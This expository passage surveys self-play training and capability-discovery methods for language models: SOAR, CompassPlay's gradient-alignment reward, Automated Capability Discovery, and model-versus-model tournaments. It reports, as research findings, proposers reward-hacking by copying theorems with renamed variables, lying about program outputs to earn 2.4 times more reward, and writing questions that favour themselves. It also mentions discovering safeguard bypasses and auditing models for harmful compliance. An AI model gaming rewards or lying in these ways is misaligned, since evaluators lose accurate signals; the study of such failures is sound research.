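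Even so, the solver got 11 of the 146 targets right at some point in three training runs, compared with only two when the proposer wrote hard versions straight away. This is better evidence that stepping stones can help a solver learn new problems, but a solver that succeeded on a target at one point in training often failed all 100 attempts when next tested.

### CompassPlay: comparing gradients

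SOAR's way of measuring progress is slow, and it gives 64 questions the same reward even if only a few were useful. *CompassPlay* scores each task separately using the solver's loss, which is higher when the solver assigns a lower probability to a correct solution. Training moves the solver's weights against the gradient of this loss.

Let g be the gradient of the loss on a proposed task and g_ref the gradient of the loss on a set of reference problems. A small training step of size η on the task lowers the reference loss by approximately

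η (g · g_ref),

where the dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. The proposer's reward is this product divided by the lengths of both gradients:

reward = cos(g, g_ref) = (g · g_ref) / (‖g‖ ‖g_ref‖).

It is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. Suppose a solver has only two weights, g_ref is (3, 4), and the solver gets two of eight attempts right on each of three tasks:

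| Task | Gradient g | g · g_ref | Length of g | Gradient reward | Difficulty reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | (4, 3) | 24 | 5 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Unaligned | (4, −3) | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Long gradient, weakly aligned | (24, −7) | 44 | 25 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

With η = 0.001, a step on the aligned task changes the weights by −0.004 and −0.003, which lowers the reference loss by about 0.004 × 3 + 0.003 × 4 = 0.024. A step on the unaligned task changes them by −0.004 and +0.003, and the two effects on the reference loss cancel out. Both tasks get the same difficulty reward.

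The last task would lower the reference loss the most, by about 0.044, but only because its gradient is five times as long. Dividing by the gradients' lengths stops the proposer from earning more reward just by making gradients longer. In a comparison with one run of each version, the solver did 2 to 3 points better with this division.

Cowsik and colleagues' reward also uses gradients, but it favours tasks that keep the solver moving in its recent direction, whereas CompassPlay favours tasks that move it in the direction of problems that somebody chose.

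### Results in coding and theorem proving

The coding experiment used Absolute Zero's tasks and a 7-billion-parameter model in both roles. The reference set was 32 problems from MATH with worked solutions. The solver never trained on these problems, and the proposer never saw them. The table shows average accuracy on three coding and five mathematics benchmarks:

| Proposer's reward | Runs | Coding | Mathematics |
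|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| None, only the solver's reward | 1 | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Difficulty | 3 | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| Gradient alignment | 3 | 58.4 | 50.4 |

The gradient-alignment reward beat the difficulty reward by 1.5 points in coding, where scores varied by less than 1 point between runs. It led by 2.7 points in mathematics, but the gradient-alignment runs differed from each other by about as much. As in Absolute Zero, most of the improvement over the starting model came without any reward for the proposer.

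Each training step took about 37% longer with gradient alignment than with the difficulty reward. After 69 GPU-hours (the number of graphics processors times the hours they ran), it was ahead by only 1.0 point in coding and 0.7 in mathematics. Some of its final lead therefore comes from using more computation.

The theorem-proving experiment used the 3,323 target theorems from Bailey and colleagues' work on guided conjecturing, with one run per method. Here the reference gradient came from the solver's own proof of the theorem in the proposer's prompt, so the proposer learned to return that theorem with its variables renamed. By the 75th round, 96% of the conjectures eligible for reward were near copies.

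To prevent this, *CompassPlay* multiplies the reward by 1 − J, where J is the share of words and symbols that the conjecture and the original theorem have in common. The share of copies then stayed below 0.5% from round 60 onwards. After 150 rounds, the solver had proved 2,031 of the targets (61.1%), compared with 2,010 (60.5%) under the difficulty reward.

That difference is below 1.1 points, the threshold under which Bailey and colleagues advise caution. *CompassPlay* instead emphasises speed, because the new method reached 2,010 targets after 93 rounds, with 40% fewer GPU-hours. But when progress is slow, a lead of a few theorems corresponds to a large difference in time, and with single runs a lead of that size could be luck.

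Between rounds 15 and 115, the version that mostly copied theorems was ahead of the difficulty reward by an average of 3.1 targets, compared with 13.6 for the version that discouraged copying. If a proposer that repeats known theorems does no worse than one rewarded for difficulty, new conjectures may have added little in this experiment.

### The price of measuring progress

A SOAR run used 32 graphics processors for 48 to 60 hours, or roughly 1,500 to 1,900 GPU-hours, to train a 3-billion-parameter model. Most of the computation goes into training copies of the solver, 3,200 of them in a run of 200 rounds. Sundaram and colleagues also had the solver make four times as many attempts at each hard MATH problem, without adding new questions. It reached 12.4%, well below SOAR's 19.1%, but probably took much less computation. Using 128 easier problems picked at random from MATH worked at least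 as well as SOAR and needed no proposer, but this is only an option for someone who already has suitable problems.

A run of *CompassPlay*'s coding experiment took about 95 GPU-hours. *CompassPlay* also rebuilt SOAR for comparison, and that version scored below the untrained model after 109 GPU-hours. This result is weak evidence about SOAR itself, because it comes from a single run of 20 rounds instead of up to 200, with several changes to the method.

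CompassPlay uses less computation than SOAR but needs more information about its target problems. SOAR needs only their final answers, whereas CompassPlay needs a full solution to compute a gradient. In Lean, CompassPlay therefore computes its gradient from theorems the solver has already proved and cannot directly target a theorem that nobody has proved.

Both methods depend on people to choose the problems that define progress. This protects against hard but pointless tasks, but it also limits what the proposer can discover. SOAR's questions helped on OlympiadBench, but those are also competition problems with short answers that a program can check. A batch of questions would earn no reward for teaching the solver a branch of mathematics that none of the hard problems required.

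## Model-written tasks as tests of another model's abilities

SOAR and CompassPlay use a proposer's tasks to train a solver. People can also use such tasks to find out what an existing model can do, including things they never thought to test, some of which could be dangerous. A task that the solver always passes is useless for training, but it may reveal an ability that the solver's developers didn't know about.

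### Automated Capability Discovery

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, had a "scientist" model write tasks for a "subject" model. These are the proposer and the solver under other names, and one model can play both roles. Each round goes as follows:

1. The proposer sees an earlier task family with its code, and summaries of several others. A family is a short Python program with two tasks that test the same ability, instructions for the solver and a scoring function.
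2. The proposer writes a new family and can revise it up to five times. It sees how the solver did, so it can fix faults and adjust the difficulty.
3. GPT-4o compares the new family with the five most similar ones in the archive and decides whether it is "interestingly new". If not, the system discards it.
4. The solver makes five attempts and passes if at least 60% succeed. The scoring function checks answers directly where there is only one right answer. For open-ended tasks, such as writing a story, it asks GPT-4o for a verdict.

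Lu and colleagues ran 5,000 rounds with each of three pairs of models:

| Proposer | Solver | New task families |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1,330 |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | 1,395 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | GPT-4o | 2,873 |

The first run cost $450. GPT-4o passed about 89% of its own task families according to the automatic scores, with pass rates ranging from 55% in advanced mathematics to 100% in legal writing, dialogue and recipes. About 20% of its proposals still counted as new at the end of the run.

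To check the first run, Lu and colleagues paid people to review a sample of its tasks for up to two minutes each. They found that 92.2% of the tasks made sense and matched their descriptions. Their verdicts on the answers mostly agreed with the automatic ones, with an F1 score of 0.86 (1 would be perfect agreement). The automatic scores were slightly too high. On tasks that people rated as harder, the pass rate fell steeply when people judged the answers but hardly changed when the scoring was automatic.

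The automatic scores are therefore least reliable on the hardest tasks, where a success would be most informative. The human verdicts may not be much more reliable there, since two minutes is little time to check a difficult answer.

### The surprises it found

Lu and colleagues also wanted the system to pick out surprising results, but this didn't work well. The participants called 37% of the results surprising, too many to be useful, and the model's own choices often seemed wrong to the researchers, so they chose the examples by hand.

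Some of the failures are clear. GPT-4o answered 10 instead of 12 when asked to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4. It gave eight symbols when asked for the next three in a pattern. Llama 3 8B used the right formula for the monthly payment on a five-year, $20,000 car loan at 5% interest, but it miscalculated a power and answered $382.00 instead of $377.42.

The successes are less convincing. Lu and colleagues report that GPT-4o solved a new variant of Einstein's riddle, a logic puzzle about neighbours and their pets, and that they could not find this variant online. But the version they print is the classic puzzle from the 1960s, with most of the clues matching word for word. GPT-4o answered correctly, but it may have memorised the answer.

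In three of the four examples printed from Sonnet's run, the answer seems to belong to another task. One task asks for a sentence in the invented language Lojban, but the answer is about Ithkuil, another invented language. Another asks for a language for a species called the Resonants, but the answer describes the Chromavores instead.

In the third, a supposed failure, the task was to encode "THE QUICK BROWN FOX" using colour words, but GPT-4o used animals. Its encoding is correct for every letter, so it may have been answering a companion task about animals. Each family contains two tasks, and the instructions for one may have ended up next to the answer to the other.

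### What a failure, a success and silence can show

A failure is evidence of a weakness only if the task is valid. In one task, GPT-4o had to reverse the words of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", capitalise each word and then replace "dog" with "cat". It left "Dog" in place, and Lu and colleagues counted this as a missed step. But the second step had already changed "dog" to "Dog", so a case-sensitive search for "dog" would find nothing to replace. The proposer could have made the task valid by saying whether capitals matter.

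A success is evidence of an ability only if someone can check the answer. One task asked GPT-4o to identify a solid object from descriptions of its front, side and top views. The front view was a square base with a triangular top. GPT-4o answered that the object was a pyramid, 3 units high from base to apex, with a total height of 5 units. Lu and colleagues list this answer as surprisingly good spatial reasoning.

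However, a pyramid looks like a plain triangle from the front. The measurements make more sense for a block 2 units tall with a pyramid 3 units tall on top, both 4 units wide and deep. The task would have been easier to check if it had described that object and asked for its volume, which is 32 + 16 = 48 cubic units.

An ability may be missing from the tests because the proposer didn't think of it. When GPT-4o wrote the tasks, none of their 25 categories was about inventing languages. Sonnet wrote 54 tasks in such a category, and GPT-4o passed 87% of them by the automatic scores. The first run alone gave little indication of whether GPT-4o could invent languages.

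Lu and colleagues tried three shorter runs with different random seeds and found much the same spread of tasks each time. They see this as a sign that the method is reliable, but it also suggests that repeating a run with the same proposer would miss the same things again.

The pass mark can also hide abilities. A solver that succeeds on one attempt in five has only about a 6% chance of succeeding at least three times out of five. That may not matter for writing recipes, but an ability that works a fifth of the time can still be dangerous.

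### Weaker models testing stronger ones

None of these three pairs had a proposer clearly weaker than the solver. People would have such a proposer if they had to test a new model with an older one they trusted more. Several tournaments offer indirect evidence about how well this would work.

In *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025), six models set each other questions about what a piece of code prints. Running the code gives the right answer, so a weak proposer can ask a question it can't answer itself. Each model sets one question per round for 50 rounds, and its questions can't be too similar to its earlier ones. The questions are multiple-choice, and each solver answers each one several times, with the options in a different order each time.

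Gould and colleagues found that weaker models could reliably tell stronger ones apart. Under one of their two scoring methods, a solver beats another on a question if its accuracy is more than 5 percentage points higher. A weak proposer can therefore separate two strong solvers even with a question that both usually get right.

The players are also told that they score a point for every question they answer correctly, including their own, which encourages a weak proposer to write questions it can answer. Gould and colleagues found that models could write questions that favoured themselves. In *You Really Didn't Get That?*, a study of Chinese online comments, most of the eight models also did better on questions they had written.

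*LivingArena* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2026) lets the proposer look for its opponent's weak points. The proposer sees its opponent's earlier answers, then writes a question with an answer and a way to check it. Three models that aren't competing must all accept the question before the opponent sees it. Ten models played 3,600 rounds, with questions on subjects from mathematics to history.

The table shows the most accurate solver, the two least accurate, and Claude Opus 4.6, which had the most questions rejected:

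| Model | Accuracy as solver | Rounds as proposer that exposed a failure | Questions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.6% | 23.1% | 9.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.3% | 4.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 66.6% | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 64.7% | 3.1% | 20.8% |

The weakest solvers seldom found a question that their opponents couldn't answer. GPT-5.5's nine opponents had 360 rounds to test it. If the judges rejected their questions at the usual rate, the nine opponents together found only about four questions that GPT-5.5 couldn't answer.

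The weaknesses the proposers did find were often real. Solvers got 18.3% of a different proposer's questions wrong in subjects where they had failed before, compared with 3.6% in other subjects. However, Chen and colleagues have not had experts check the judges' decisions, and models can share mistakes, as they do when a majority vote produces a wrong label.

This sort of evaluation can easily go wrong, as an example from *League of LLMs* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) shows. Eight models set, answered and marked each other's questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked for the value, at a certain point, of an infinite series in which the sign of the nth term depends on whether the base-3 digits of n add up to an odd or even number. Most of the models got it wrong.

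Guo and colleagues praise the question as highly novel and argue that DeepSeek-R1 failed because it rewrote the sum as a product over the prime numbers, a technique it had memorized for a different kind of series. But the place values in base 3 (1, 3, 9 and so on) are all odd, so the base-3 digits of n add up to an odd number exactly when n is odd. The signs therefore alternate, which makes this a famous series, and its value at the point in question is −1/2. The technique works for this series, apart from a change of sign, so DeepSeek-R1 was not wrong to try it, though it may have made some other mistake.

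None of these studies directly measures whether a weaker model can discover an ability in a stronger model that it lacks itself. To find out, researchers could have a weak model write tasks for a strong one and use an outside checker to mark the answers. The weak model would then try each task the strong one passed several times, starting from scratch each time. Researchers would also need to identify some of the strong model's abilities through other tests, to see how many the weak model had missed.

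### Why rewarding failure misses strengths

A valid task with a reliable check can have four outcomes, depending on which of the two models can do it:

| | Solver fails | Solver passes |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer would pass | A weakness | An ability they share |
| Proposer would fail | A limit they share | A strength the proposer lacks |

Rewarding a proposer when the solver fails suits a search for weaknesses. In *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation* (2025), for example, one model examines another's right and wrong answers, predicts which kinds of question the other will get wrong, and writes new questions to test the prediction. But this reward gives the proposer no reason to look for unexpected strengths, because a task that reveals one earns it nothing. For about 5% of the valid puzzles in Henniger and Poesia's duels, the opponent found a solution but the proposer failed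 when it later tried its own puzzle. The proposer won none of those rounds.

Rewarding the proposer when solvers fail also encourages questions that no solver could answer through skill. Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues (2026) give the example "What number am I thinking of?" in *how to measure intelligence beyond human scale*. They suggest instead rewarding the proposer for questions that distinguish between several solvers. The proposer asks a yes-or-no question and commits to an answer, and each solver gives the probability that this answer is "yes". The proposer's reward increases as these probabilities vary more.

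If nobody can know the answer, sensible solvers should all answer 50%, and the proposer gets no reward. If three solvers answer 90% and two answer 10%, the variance of their answers is about 0.15, out of a maximum of 0.24 for five solvers. The proposer can get this reward even if it can't answer the question itself, so the reward could in principle help a weak model find a strength in a strong one.

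In practice, rewarding proposers for questions that divide solvers also rewarded lying. Han and colleagues tested 11 models, and in one version the questions were about a program's output. The proposer gave a wrong output as the correct answer 13% of the time, and those questions earned it 2.4 times as much as honest ones. The false answers probably divided solvers that worked out the program's output from those that suspected a trick. Using the program's real output as the answer would remove this incentive, but only for questions that a program can settle.

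A weak proposer can test a solver for an ability that the proposer itself lacks, but it needs tasks whose answers it can check but not find. Planted tasks, which are built from a known answer, can meet this need. For example, a model that can differentiate but not integrate can choose a function, differentiate it, and ask the solver for a function with that derivative. Documents can help in a similar way. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) argues that turning a passage into a question is much easier than answering that question without the passage.

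*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* describes a contest in which eight models write and solve difficult mathematics problems, and humans make the final ruling in hard cases.

### Open-ended probing or a list of threats

The main argument for open-ended probing is that nobody can list every ability a new model might have. Lu and colleagues call the abilities such a list would miss "unknown unknowns", and note that their system could discover a way around a model's safeguards before the public does. The search is cheap, since trying thousands of ideas costs a few hundred dollars. Using several different proposers should also cover more ground, as the comparison between GPT-4o and Sonnet suggests.

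The alternative is to start with a particular threat and work out which abilities it would require. *SecProbe* (2026) does this for coding agents, starting from known classes of security flaw. After each round it estimates each agent's ability, each task's difficulty and how sharply each task separates strong agents from weak ones. It then chooses or writes new tasks where the estimates are least certain.

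Basing tasks on a list of threats makes a negative result more informative. If a model fails all 200 of a set of valid, independent tasks that require the same ability, it would probably pass fewer than 1.5% of such tasks. A proposer that chooses its own topics may write no tasks about the ability that matters most. But a list of threats covers only the dangers its authors foresaw.

The two approaches can be combined. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025) has a model divide a field into separate abilities before it writes any tasks, which makes gaps easier to see. For mathematics, the model identified 78 abilities and wrote more than 8,500 tasks. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) recommend supplementing benchmarks with a few long, messy real-world tasks, which people then study closely. They argue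 that such tasks can give early warning of abilities that short, automatically marked tests miss. Lu and colleagues likewise present their system as a supplement to existing safety tests.

Even when testers agree on what to look for, the choice of proposer can change the result. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) studied automated audits, in which one model tries to draw out bad behaviour from another. When GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.5 each audited DeepSeek V4 Flash, they found very different rates of compliance with harmful requests. A low rate from a single auditor may therefore only mean that the auditor was poorly suited to testing that model.
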